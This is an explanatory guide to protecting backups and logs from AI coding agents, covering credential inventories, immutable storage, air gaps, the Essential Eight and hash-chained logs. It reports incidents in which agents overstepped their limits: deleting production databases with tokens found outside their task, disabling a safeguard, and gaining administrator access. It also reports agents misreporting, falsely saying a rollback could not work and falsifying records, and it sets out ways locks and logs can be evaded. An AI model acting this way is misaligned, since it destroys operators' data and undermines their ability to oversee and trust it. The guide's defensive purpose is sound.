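The OpenAI agents may be unrepresentative in the other direction. They ran without the safeguards customers get, on a test of hacking skill that included tasks they probably could not complete. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, and a company that writes its own instructions for an agent may not get the same reduction.

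The evidence about what agents can do is much firmer. They have gained administrator access to production systems, deleted a version history, disabled a safeguard that was blocking a deletion, and falsified records of their own actions.

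## Keeping the power to delete backups away from agents

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The backups disappeared with it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, when he still expected to lose three months of data.

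The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

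Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he didn't know it could do more. It gave access to everything in his Railway account, including live systems. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. The API did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence, but if this one is right, the deletion was a mistake, not an attempt to prevent a restore. The token made the deletion possible despite the written rules.

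Crane and Railway explain the loss of the backups differently. Crane says that Railway stored each volume's backups in the same volume, and quotes the company's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion spread from the volume to its backups and made them look unavailable. Either way, Crane could not restore them himself.

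PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up backups.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. After the accident, Railway added the same delay to the API and to backup deletions. On 13 April, a human customer had already used the same command to delete the wrong live volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

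### Two other accidents

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. The agent's operator, Alexey Grigorev, had let it run the scripts that managed the whole platform, so it did not need a stray access token. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his alexeyondata blog.

The scripts used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of the ones it manages. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. The list was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev told the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive containing the old list. The agent loaded that list and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed the live database, the network and the automatic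 snapshots.

Grigorev was watching at the time. The agent had argued that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, and he found this logical. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Both companies got their data back because the host held a copy that the customer's credentials could not delete. Neither had known that the copy existed. The steps below are a way to set up such a copy deliberately.

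In a July 2025 accident, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An operator who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

### List every credential within reach

An inventory should include the credentials a company has given an agent and any others the agent could find. Common places to look are settings files, saved browser sessions, old commands that contain passwords, and mailboxes that receive password-reset links. An ordinary command can also reach the wrong system if a settings file points there. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a request to change one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because the settings file pointed to the live database.

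A company can search a developer's laptop for credentials by hand, scan it with software, or run the agent on a clean machine that holds only what the task requires. Searching by hand takes little setup, but the resulting list of credentials soon goes out of date. Scanners are quicker but can miss credentials in unfamiliar formats. A clean machine takes more work to set up and may inconvenience developers, but nobody has to find every forgotten file on a laptop. It is probably the best choice for an agent that can run commands.

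Expiry dates help with the credentials that a search misses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The guidance is for testing AI systems, but an expired token in a forgotten file is just as harmless in live use. Expiry does little about a token that is still valid, since an agent may need it for only a few seconds.

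The inventory is incomplete if an access log shows the agent using a credential that isn't on it. A company can also leave a decoy token in a file and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert would let the company catch the agent looking for access before it found a token that worked.

### Work out what each one can delete

A credential created for one task may allow many others, as Crane discovered. He complains that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab says that Railway had tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that its website did not make the choice obvious. Limiting the token to staging would have protected the live database. But a token for managing live web addresses has to reach the live project, and limiting it to that project would not stop it from deleting the disk there. It also needs a limit on which actions it allows.

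An account can make a backup useless without deleting it, for example by destroying the encryption key, shortening the retention period, or dropping a database from the nightly job. Some accounts can do none of these things but can reset the password of one that can. The list should therefore include any credential that one already on it can read, create or reset. Each addition needs the same check, until there are no more to add.

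Reading the host's documentation is the easiest way to find out what a credential can do, but the documentation may be vague or out of date. Testing the credential on a throwaway disk with a throwaway backup might take an afternoon and is much more reliable. If a test deletion succeeds when it should fail according to the inventory, the inventory is wrong. If neither the documentation nor the test gives a clear answer, it is safest to assume that the credential can delete everything.

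Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to maintain its booking website. The chain copies its database every night to storage at another company. The agent can access four credentials.

| Credential | Where the agent gets it | What it can destroy | What it can destroy after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test database password | Issued for the task | Test data | Test data (no fix needed) |
| Token for web addresses | An old settings file | The live database and its snapshots | Nothing, once the chain revokes it |
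| Login for infrastructure scripts | Issued for updates | Everything the scripts manage, including the live database and its snapshots | Nothing, if it can only propose changes |
| Backup upload key | Settings of the nightly job | Every copy at the other company, because it can delete as well as add | Nothing already stored, if it can only add copies |

Before the fixes, the agent could use either the token or the infrastructure login to destroy the live database, and the upload key to destroy every remaining copy. The chain should fix the upload key first. If that were the only fix, the agent could still take the website down, but the chain could restore the previous night's copy and lose at most a day of bookings.

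### Give the backups a separate owner

The fix to the upload key works only if the agent has no other way into the backup storage. The safest arrangement is to put the backups under an account that the main system's administrators do not control.

| Arrangement | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate role in the same cloud account | Almost nothing | An administrator of the account can usually take over the role |
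| A separate account with the same company login | Some setup and a second set of permissions | Whoever controls the company login may control both accounts |
| A separate account with its own login | Extra passwords and security devices to manage | Staff may lose access if the people who hold them leave |

Storm-0501 used one directory's administrator rights to take over a cloud account, so only the last arrangement would protect against a similar attack. That arrangement carries a real risk of locking the company out of its own backups, so at least two people should hold sign-in credentials and test them regularly.

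Keeping systems separate may cost less than people expect. Grigorev went against the agent's advice and added a new website to the infrastructure that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He then had to upgrade his Amazon support plan to get help quickly, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

To test the separation, an administrator can reset a backup manager's password in the company directory and try to sign in to the backup account with the new password. If that works, or if reset links for the backup account go to a mailbox that the agent can read, the two systems are still connected.

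### Let production add copies but not remove them

Production, the live system, can push copies of its data to the backup account with a key that can only add files, or the backup system can sign in to production and pull them. Pushing is simpler. With pulling, production needs no backup credential, but the backup system holds a key that can read the company's live data, which makes it a more attractive target for thieves.

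An agent whose key only lets it add files can still destroy backups if a new file replaces an old one with the same name. Versioning prevents this by keeping both. A retention rule that keeps only the newest 14 copies is also a weakness, because an agent could upload 14 worthless ones and push out every good one. A rule that keeps each copy for 14 days avoids this, although the extra files might fill the storage.

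The main drawback is that production can no longer delete its own old backups. Some backup programs are designed to delete old copies and will report errors when they can't. The backup account has to remove expired copies instead, under a fixed rule that production cannot change. The storage system can also enforce such a rule against its own administrators.

Once a month, someone should use the production system's key to try to delete a test backup. If the deletion works, the protection has failed. A sudden jump in the number of backups, or a sharp fall in their size, also needs investigating.

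### Delay every deletion

A delay keeps a deleted copy recoverable for a while. It helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time:

*shortest safe delay = longest gap between checks + time needed to respond*

If a company checks its backups every Monday and needs two days to act on a problem, it should delay deletions by at least nine days. Railway's 48-hour delay might not cover a weekend. If an agent deleted a disk at 5 p.m. on Friday and staff noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would have ended 16 hours earlier.

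Longer delays require more storage. A company that deletes 50 gigabytes of old backups a day would hold an extra 700 gigabytes with a 14-day delay. The company would also take longer to erase personal data when a customer asked. For most companies, these drawbacks are probably small compared with losing a database.

A deletion delay fails if the credential that deletes a copy can also cancel the delay. It may also fail if nobody sees the warning. Railway emails the account holder a link to restore a deleted volume, according to an automated reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026). The email is of little use if nobody reads that inbox or if the agent manages it.

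Data can also be lost without deleting a disk. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer deleted tables inside a database but left the disk in place. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, but someone replied that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers deleted disks. An agent with the database password could empty the database without triggering the delay.

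### Require two people for exceptions

Sometimes a company has to delete a backup before it expires, for example if a court orders it to destroy certain records. Early deletion should then require approval from two people, each using their own account.

Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. He suggests, among other things, typing the volume's name, but an agent that already has the volume's details could do that easily. Prisma reports that agents also get past warnings, in some cases because the error message includes the option that skips them. Approval by text message or on a separate device would be stronger, provided the agent can't read the messages or use the device.

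A person can also approve the wrong thing. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's own agent deleted the disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Abdelwahab says this agent submits all destructive operations to the user for review. The customer may have approved the deletion without understanding it, or the review step may have failed or not yet existed.

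If each of two reviewers misses a bad deletion 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, the figure could be close to 20%. Grigorev had only the agent's explanation, and he found it persuasive. Reviewers should therefore see the list of copies that will be deleted, taken directly from the backup system.

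Two-person approval is slow, and a one-person business cannot do it without help. The owner could ask an outside accountant or IT contractor to be the second approver, or refuse early deletions altogether. If approvals regularly arrive within seconds, probably nobody is reading the requests. Frequent exceptions suggest the retention period is too long, or that people have started using the process for routine work.

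### Test the result against the Essential Eight

The Essential Eight is a set of eight security measures from ASD, including regular backups. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, regularly updated) defines three levels above zero, each meant to counter a more capable attacker than the last. The Level One attacker uses widely available tools and looks for easy victims. The Level Two attacker puts more effort into taking over administrator accounts, and may destroy every backup those accounts can reach. The Level Three attacker adapts to each victim's defences.

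ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* lists which accounts must not be able to alter or delete backups at each maturity level. The last column of the table, which is not part of ASD's model, extends these rules to agents.

| Level | Accounts that cannot alter or delete backups | Test for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary users | The agent's own account cannot alter or delete a backup |
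| Two | Ordinary users and administrators, except backup administrators | No credential within the agent's reach can do so, and none belongs to a backup administrator |
| Three | Everyone, including backup administrators until the retention period ends | The agent could not delete a backup early even with a backup administrator's credential |

From Level Two upwards, the test has to cover every credential the agent can reach, not just the account the company gave it. PocketOS could have met the Level One rule on deletion, because that rule covers only ordinary users and the stray token had an administrator's powers. It would have failed Level Two, unless it counted the account's owner as a backup administrator. Small companies often have one account that does everything, so they can meet the wording of Level Two without gaining much protection, a gap that Level Three closes.

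Some of the model's other rules would also suit agents. From Level One, administrator accounts can't use email or the internet unless the organisation has explicitly authorised them to use online services. An agent that reads incoming email could encounter a planted instruction, so it shouldn't hold an administrator's credential. From Level Two, organisations must disable administrator access after 45 days without use. Applying this rule to tokens would disable many forgotten ones before an agent found them.

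An organisation can meet a level and still have exceptions, as long as it documents, approves and regularly reviews them. Anyone relying on a company's Level Three rating should therefore ask whether its agents are among the exceptions.

Few organisations are likely to pass the stricter tests soon. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 22% of Australian federal entities reached Level Two overall in 2025. That result covers all eight measures, so some entities that fell short may still have had adequate backup controls. ASD launched a successor, the ASD Essentials, in October 2026 and is maintaining both frameworks during the transition. iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports that organisations will describe their security area by area instead of by level. The backup rules are still a useful checklist even if the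 levels disappear.

### What agents can still do for backups

Looking after backups is repetitive work that people tend to neglect, and agents could help with it. An agent could notice that a nightly job had failed, find the cause and start another copy within minutes. Keeping agents away from backups entirely might leave more backups broken, but most of this work does not require the power to delete anything.

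| Task | Should an agent do it? |
|---|---|
| Check that last night's backup ran, and investigate failures | Yes |
| Start an extra backup | Yes, with limits on number and size |
| Restore a copy to a new, isolated system | Yes, if it may read the data |
| Change the schedule, or what a backup includes | It can propose the change for a person to make |
| Restore over the live system | It can prepare the restore, but a person should start it |
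| Delete copies, shorten retention or cancel a delay | No |
| Manage backup keys or accounts, or approve exceptions | No |

Restoring to a new system is safer because a mistake leaves the original intact. Railway's point-in-time recovery for MySQL databases, for example, builds a new database beside the old one and does not finish if a required file is missing.

Ordinary software can do many of these jobs without an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), written by six agencies, advises organisations to consider other, possibly less risky, ways of handling repetitive tasks. Grigorev now has a fixed program that restores the newest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and then deletes the previous day's test copy. This program still needs to be listed in the credential inventory, because a mistake in its permissions could let it delete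 the live database.

Even when an agent investigates failures, the backup system should send its own alerts to a person, so that the person can catch a wrong report like the one Lemkin received.

It is harder to decide whether an agent should be able to read backups. At Level Three of the Essential Eight, only backup administrators may read them, so an agent that checks their contents would need an exception. The agent could instead check file sizes, dates and job results. These reveal much less about customers, but the agent might miss a backup that someone had quietly corrupted. A company with very sensitive data may reasonably prefer to have a fixed program open the backups and pass only the results to the agent.

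## Choosing storage that refuses deletion

Taking deletion rights away from an agent works only if the company has found every credential the agent can reach. Immutable storage protects backups if the company missed one, because it can reject a deletion command even from an administrator. An air-gapped backup has no connection over which the agent could send the command.

### Who can lift the lock

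Like ordinary storage, immutable storage checks whether an account has permission to delete a file, but it also checks whether the file's lock has expired. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, Amazon's cloud service stores an expiry date with each locked file and rejects attempts to delete or overwrite that version before then. The check runs on Amazon's computers, so an intruder who controls every machine the customer owns still can't switch it off.

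The lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can override it. This mode offers little protection against an administrator who has that permission, because Amazon's website adds the override to delete requests by default. In compliance mode, nobody can override the lock, including the root user, who owns the account and can do almost everything else.

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud's Bucket Lock make a similar distinction between locked and unlocked retention policies. AWS also sells a separate backup service that locks a whole vault of backups.

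| Service | An administrator can lift it | Nobody can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| AWS files | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
| AWS backup vaults | Governance mode | Compliance mode, after a grace period of at least three days |
| Azure | Unlocked policy | Locked policy |
| Google Cloud | Unlocked policy | Locked policy |

A company can check which kind of lock it has by setting up a spare container with the same settings and trying to shorten its retention period. Trying to delete a file won't show the difference, because an unlocked Azure policy blocks the deletion just as a locked one does. But an administrator can remove an unlocked policy and try again, which may be how Storm-0501 got past some of its victim's policies. Microsoft recommends unlocked policies only for testing, and suggests locking them within about a day. The status of an AWS vault can also mislead, because it's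 shown as locked during the grace period, when an administrator can still remove the lock.

A legal hold is a lock with no end date. Companies use it when a court case or an audit might require the data. On AWS, anyone with the relevant permission can remove one, so it is no stronger than governance mode. After a suspected break-in, a legal hold can still keep old backups from expiring while investigators work out which ones are clean.

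Locked files can also appear deleted. If a delete request doesn't specify a version, AWS reports success and hides the file behind a marker, but the locked version is still there. Staff who find an empty folder should check for hidden versions before they conclude that the files are gone.

### How a locked backup can still fail

The most common weakness is probably a short retention period. A 14-day lock no longer protects a backup on day 15, so the period needs to allow for an attack being discovered late, just as a deletion delay does. The UK NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024) gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. That takes about 42 copies instead of 365, although a company that had to go back six months might lose up to an extra month of work. An agent that controls the backup schedule could also give new backups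 a retention period of one day. AWS vaults allow this unless the customer has set a minimum.

Closing the account bypasses even the strictest lock. AWS says this is the only way to delete a compliance-mode file early. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and then deletes the contents of its backup vaults, even if they are locked. Google Cloud blocks the deletion of any project that contains a locked policy, but the project's owner can remove the block. If an Azure customer stops paying, Microsoft applies its normal contract terms on data, even to files under an active policy. An agent that pays a company's bills might be able to destroy the company's backups without any access to the storage. The people who own the backup account should also control its billing and read the email sent to it.

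Locks depend on a clock. Cloud providers run their own, but a storage device in a company's server room may use one that an administrator can set. If the device relies on that clock alone, moving it forward by 30 days would end every 30-day lock. Buyers should ask how a device handles a sudden change of date, and test this on a spare device.

A lock on a backup doesn't always cover its encryption key. Google Cloud won't let customers destroy a key in its key service while that key protects unexpired files in a locked bucket. The NCSC suggests printing the master key and keeping it in a safe. It also warns that an attacker could disable every account that can open the backups, and recommends agreeing on a passphrase that staff can give the provider by phone. On AWS, an administrator can temporarily block a restore by disabling a machine image, even one stored in a locked vault, though another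 administrator can reverse this.

Anyone who can physically reach a storage device can remove its disks, which defeats most deletion locks. An AI agent can't do that, but many servers contain a small second computer that lets administrators control the hardware remotely. Cohesity, which sells backup products, notes in *Ransomware vs. the last line of defense* (2026) that attackers sometimes use such management interfaces to wipe backups.

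The lock is software, so it may have flaws. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine running almost any major version of Linux released since 2017. Cohesity discusses it as a threat to the servers that companies back up, but many storage devices run Linux too. An intruder who could run a program on an unpatched device might be able to take control of it and write directly to the disks, bypassing the lock.

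Neither Microsoft nor AWS's backup service charges extra for locking, but the customer has to keep paying to store data it can't delete. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, a company that mistakenly locks a five-terabyte test file for ten years would pay $12,000 for it. If an AWS customer sets a backup's retention to "Always" in a compliance-mode vault, it can never delete that backup once the grace period ends. An agent with permission to set retention periods could run up storage bills on purpose by locking worthless files for decades. Companies can prevent that by setting a maximum retention period.

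Locks can also conflict with privacy law. People in the EU and the UK can often require a company to erase their personal data, and a company can't remove one customer from a locked backup. It could keep a list of erased customers and delete their data again after any restore. Or it could encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request, but then anyone who controls the keys can destroy the data. Companies should take legal advice before they lock a backup, since they can't undo it.

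### Ransomware against locked snapshots

Cohesity tested its own products against real ransomware. Between January 2025 and May 2026, its laboratory, REDLab, ran 53 ransomware families on servers that its software was backing up, including Windows machines, virtual machines and databases. After each attack, the researchers checked whether the next scheduled backup ran, which alarms it set off, and whether they could restore a clean system.

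According to Cohesity, ransomware could make the backup job fail, the job could finish but copy encrypted or corrupted files, or the job could finish unharmed. Failure is the easiest to notice. Cohesity considers the second outcome the most dangerous, because the software reports success.

The results differ between Cohesity's two products. The first 14 families ran against NetBackup alone, because the company added DataProtect to the laboratory only in August 2025. DataProtect kept a recoverable snapshot in all 39 later tests. Cohesity's appendix puts 14 of those 39 families in the first category and 25 in the second, apparently based on what happened to NetBackup. If so, nearly two-thirds of those attacks left NetBackup saving damaged files while its jobs appeared to succeed.

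No strain altered an immutable snapshot. This is encouraging, but not all 53 tests count as evidence, because Cohesity checked only whether NetBackup's software survived the first 14 families. Even if the other 39 were a random sample of all ransomware, seeing no successful attacks would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

Cohesity also has an interest in the result, though it offers its test records to independent researchers and warns that customers' results will vary. A bigger limitation is that the ransomware ran automatically, with nobody directing it. A skilled intruder could find the account that manages the storage and try to close it, or wait for the locks to expire. Cohesity found that the strains that did affect backups used shared credentials rather than breaking into the backup platform. Although the tests are good evidence that locks stop common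 ransomware, we can't infer much from them about an agent that can change its plan when a command fails.

### Tapes, vaults and one-way links

A tape on a shelf has no software running on it and no network connection, so an agent can't erase it without a person's help. But somebody has to handle the tapes, restoring from them is slow, and the newest copy is only as recent as the last time a tape was connected.

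*Offline backups in an online world* (2019), a post by James L, a researcher at the UK's NCSC, recommends connecting a backup only when necessary and never connecting all of them at once. A small company could do this with two disks, swapping them every Monday and keeping the spare in a safe. If an agent wiped the connected disk on Sunday, the company would lose six days of work. But if nobody noticed, the company would plug in the other disk on Monday and could lose that too. A third disk that stays in the safe for a month at a time would give the company longer to notice the attack.

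Some companies use a vault that connects to the network at set times, copies the new data and disconnects. Nobody has to move storage media by hand, but the connection times are predictable. *Ransomware victims thought their backups were safe. They were wrong* quotes an NCSC warning that attackers may wait until the backup storage is connected. A vault that connects for one hour a day is exposed only 4% of the time, but an agent that can read the schedule can time its attack for that hour.

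James L describes a cloud version. When no backup is running, the storage rejects all connections and the company's credentials don't work. He thinks this gives the same confidence as unplugging a drive. That seems too generous if an agent is good at finding flaws, because the storage isn't truly air-gapped. It is still on a network, and only software keeps the agent out.

A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, for example an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. REDLab uses one-way logging to send records out of its laboratory, so that it can study live malware without letting it escape. A backup vault would use the link in the opposite direction, to let data in. An agent could still send worthless files, or a file designed to exploit a flaw in the receiving software, but it would get no reply showing whether the attack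 had worked. The company would get no reply either, so somebody would have to check at the vault that the copies had arrived. Restoring data would require another route, such as a disk carried out by hand.

### Maersk's accidental air gap

A power cut helped the shipping company Maersk recover from a cyberattack in June 2017. The malware, NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not restore victims' data. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how the malware entered through Ukrainian tax software in Maersk's Odessa office and spread around the world.

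Maersk found backups for most of its servers. But it had lost about 150 domain controllers, the servers that decide who can sign in to which systems, and without one it could not easily use the other servers. The company had set up the controllers to restore one another and had not planned for losing them all at once.

After phoning hundreds of IT staff, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office during the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee took it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

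Accounts differ on the details. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Maersk's security chief, Andrew Powell, says the surviving server was in Lagos and went to Copenhagen. Powell joined Maersk a year after the attack, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. In both accounts, a power cut saved the server.

Powell says restoring the sign-in system took nine days and that companies should aim for 24 hours. He also urges them to invest in offline backups, because NotPetya destroyed the online ones. If Maersk had deliberately kept an offline copy of one controller, it would not have had to search for one, and would probably have saved several days.

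### Why extra copies may not help

Maersk had about 150 copies of its sign-in data, but one attack could reach almost all of them. Whether a single attack can reach the copies matters more than how many there are, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a company has three backups and a 0.1 chance of losing each one. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*

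Now suppose that one credential can delete all three, and that there is a 0.1 chance of a thief getting it. The company loses everything if that happens, or if it doesn't happen but all three copies fail anyway:

*0.1 + (0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.101*

The shared credential makes a total loss about 100 times as likely. The table applies the same method to some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
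|---|---|
| Three unrelated copies | 0.001 |
| Three copies that one credential can delete | about 0.101 |
| Ten copies that one credential can delete | about 0.100 |
| Three copies, one of them beyond the credential's reach | about 0.011 |
| Two unrelated copies | 0.010 |

Moving one existing backup copy out of the credential's reach cuts the risk by about nine-tenths, while adding seven more copies under the same credential makes almost no difference.

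If an AI agent already holds the credential, the 0.1 becomes the chance that the agent misuses it, whether by mistake or on purpose. Copies can also share other weaknesses, such as the same storage software, login system or unpaid bill. Two locked copies on storage from the same manufacturer may both fail because of the same flaw, so it helps to use a different kind of storage for at least one of them.

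### Official advice and the EU's rules

The popular 3-2-1 backup rule calls for at least three copies on two devices, with one copy off site. James L points out that it doesn't require any copy to be offline. A company could follow the rule and still have the shared credential from the calculation.

The NCSC's later principles for cloud services address this more directly, suggesting that the service block deletion entirely, delay it, or refuse all destructive requests from the customer's accounts. The last option explicitly covers software accounts, so it would also apply to an AI agent's account. Exceptions would need approval through a separate channel that the customer and the provider had agreed in advance. The NCSC also wants the service to raise an alert about attempted mass deletions even when they fail, since a failed attempt may be the first sign of an attack.

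CISA, the US cyber security agency, puts more emphasis on offline copies. Its *#StopRansomware Guide* tells organisations to keep encrypted backups offline and test them regularly. It mentions immutable storage as an option but advises caution, partly because setup mistakes can be expensive.

This advice is voluntary for most companies, but banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 12 requires them to write down what they back up and how often, test their restore procedures periodically, and check the data after an incident. If they restore backups on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. Article 11 also requires yearly tests of recovery plans, and all but the smallest firms must include cyberattack scenarios.

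Article 12 does not mention immutable storage or offline copies. It requires firms to protect their restore systems from unauthorised access, but an administrator's account, or an agent using one, may be authorised. It is also unclear which systems must be separate. When asked whether the source system is the live system or the one that stores the backups, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, answered in *DORA038* that the term is not defined. A cautious firm would keep the live system, the backup storage and the system it restores to separate from one another.

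DORA is stronger on testing, while the NCSC and CISA are stronger on preventing deletion. A bank that gives agents wide access needs both, so complying with DORA's Article 12 is not enough.

### Which layers would stop a capable agent

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at finding software flaws and kept trying after thousands of failures. Cohesity expects advanced AI models to help attackers exploit new flaws faster, and reports that attackers exploited one flaw, React2Shell, within 24 hours of its disclosure. Any layer that depends on quick patching may therefore fail. The table assumes an agent with skills similar to those of the Hugging Face agents that is trying to destroy the backups.

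| Layer | What the agent would need | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the agent's deletion rights | Another credential, or a flaw that gives it one | Not reliably |
| A lock that an administrator can lift | An account with the right permission | Not reliably |
| A lock nobody can lift, on the company's own device | A flaw in the device, or access to its management interface | Uncertain |
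| A lock nobody can lift, at a cloud provider | A serious flaw at the provider, or a closed account that nobody notices | Probably |
| A vault that connects at set times | A flaw it can use while the vault is connected | Uncertain |
| A vault behind a one-way link | A flaw it can exploit without seeing any reply | Probably |
| A tape or disk in a safe | A person to fetch it | Yes, for data already on it |

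The cloud lock ranks above the company's own device mainly because a large provider maintains it. An attacker can buy the same device and practise on it in private, whereas attacks on the provider's internal systems are more likely to attract attention. The difference is only one of degree, since agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face, which also hosts other organisations' data.

The tape is the only layer in the table that doesn't depend on software working correctly, so every organisation that gives agents wide access should have something like it. But an agent might persuade an employee to bring the tape back and connect it, and the tape may hold data that was already corrupted when it was copied.

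The hotel chain whose agent maintains its booking website could sensibly keep nightly copies at the other storage company, under a 35-day lock that nobody can lift, and put a backup disk in a safe every week. The chain could recover from most accidents and attacks using the locked copies, losing a day's bookings. If an agent found a way through the lock, the chain would restore from the disk and lose up to a week's bookings.

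## Keeping logs that an agent cannot alter

A locked or offline backup survives an attack, but someone still has to work out which copies predate it. Suppose the hotel chain has 35 nightly backups and discovers that someone has been altering bookings. If its logs show that the first suspicious sign-in was nine days ago, it can restore the copy from the night before that sign-in. Without logs, it must either restore a very old copy and lose weeks of bookings, or restore a recent one and risk bringing the damage back.

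An intruder who attacks the logs can delay discovery and hide when the break-in began. Ma and Tsudik write in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first.

### Deleting records and switching them off

MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2017) covers intruders who remove traces they have left. Some delete only the entries that look odd, so the rest of the log seems normal. MITRE notes that this can delay detection, though it may not prevent it, and can make the timeline harder to reconstruct.

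Other intruders stop the system from making records. MITRE ATT&CK's *Defense Impairment* lists ways to do this on Windows, Linux and in cloud accounts. The espionage group APT29 switched off auditing for particular Microsoft 365 accounts before stealing their email, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026). Investigators cannot recover an entry that was never made, so MITRE advises companies to limit permission to change logging settings to the people who need it, and few agents would need it.

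MITRE also describes intruders who restore a cloud machine from an earlier snapshot to erase the evidence on it. An agent that can restore over a live system could erase evidence the same way, deliberately or by accident. Whoever approves such a restore should save the machine's logs first.

Until April 2026, MITRE grouped all these techniques under one heading, "Defense Evasion". It has since split that heading in two and withdrawn the entry "Impair Defenses" (T1562). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* advises companies to review any alert or dashboard that still refers to the old entry.

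### Send each record away at once

The simplest protection is to send a copy of each record to another system as soon as the event happens. An intruder who takes over the server can then delete the log there but not the copy. MITRE recommends sending records with as little delay as possible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a server that sends its records every five minutes could lose all trace of a similar deletion.

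The log system needs the same protections as the backups, including a separate login, locked storage and add-only keys.

Anyone with an administrator account on a server can usually stop the program that forwards its records to the log system. To catch this, the server can send a short "still running" record every minute, and the log system can raise an alarm when those records stop arriving. A more careful intruder might keep sending the "still running" records and hold back everything else.

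Logs should last at least as long as the backups. If a company keeps monthly backups for a year but logs for only 90 days, it can't use the logs to check most of those backups.

### Chain the records together

Someone might also break into the log system, or an administrator there might be dishonest. A hash chain makes later changes to the records detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, like the digests Hugging Face used to check its software packages. In a chain, the hash of each entry covers both the new record and the previous hash:

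*h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))*

Here m(i) is the record in entry i, h(i) is that entry's hash, and H is the hash function. Changing a record changes its hash and every hash after it.

Real hash functions need a computer, but a toy version can be calculated by hand. A number stands for each record, and the starting hash is 0. Each new hash is the last two digits of 7 × the previous hash + the record's number. If entry 1 has the hash 31 and the record in entry 2 has the number 58, the calculation for entry 2 is 7 × 31 + 58 = 275, so its hash is 75.

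| Entry | Record | Number | Hash | Hash if record 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nightly backup finished | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | Agent signed in | 58 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | Agent removed the bookings table from the backup job | 64 | 89 | 42 |
| 4 | Agent signed out | 22 | 45 | 16 |

Suppose an intruder changes record 3 to "Agent read the backup job's settings", which has the number 17. The hash of entry 3 should now be 42, but the log still contains 89, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the change. A more careful intruder would also replace the last two hashes with 42 and 16. Every hash would then be correct, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 45, could tell that the log had been changed.

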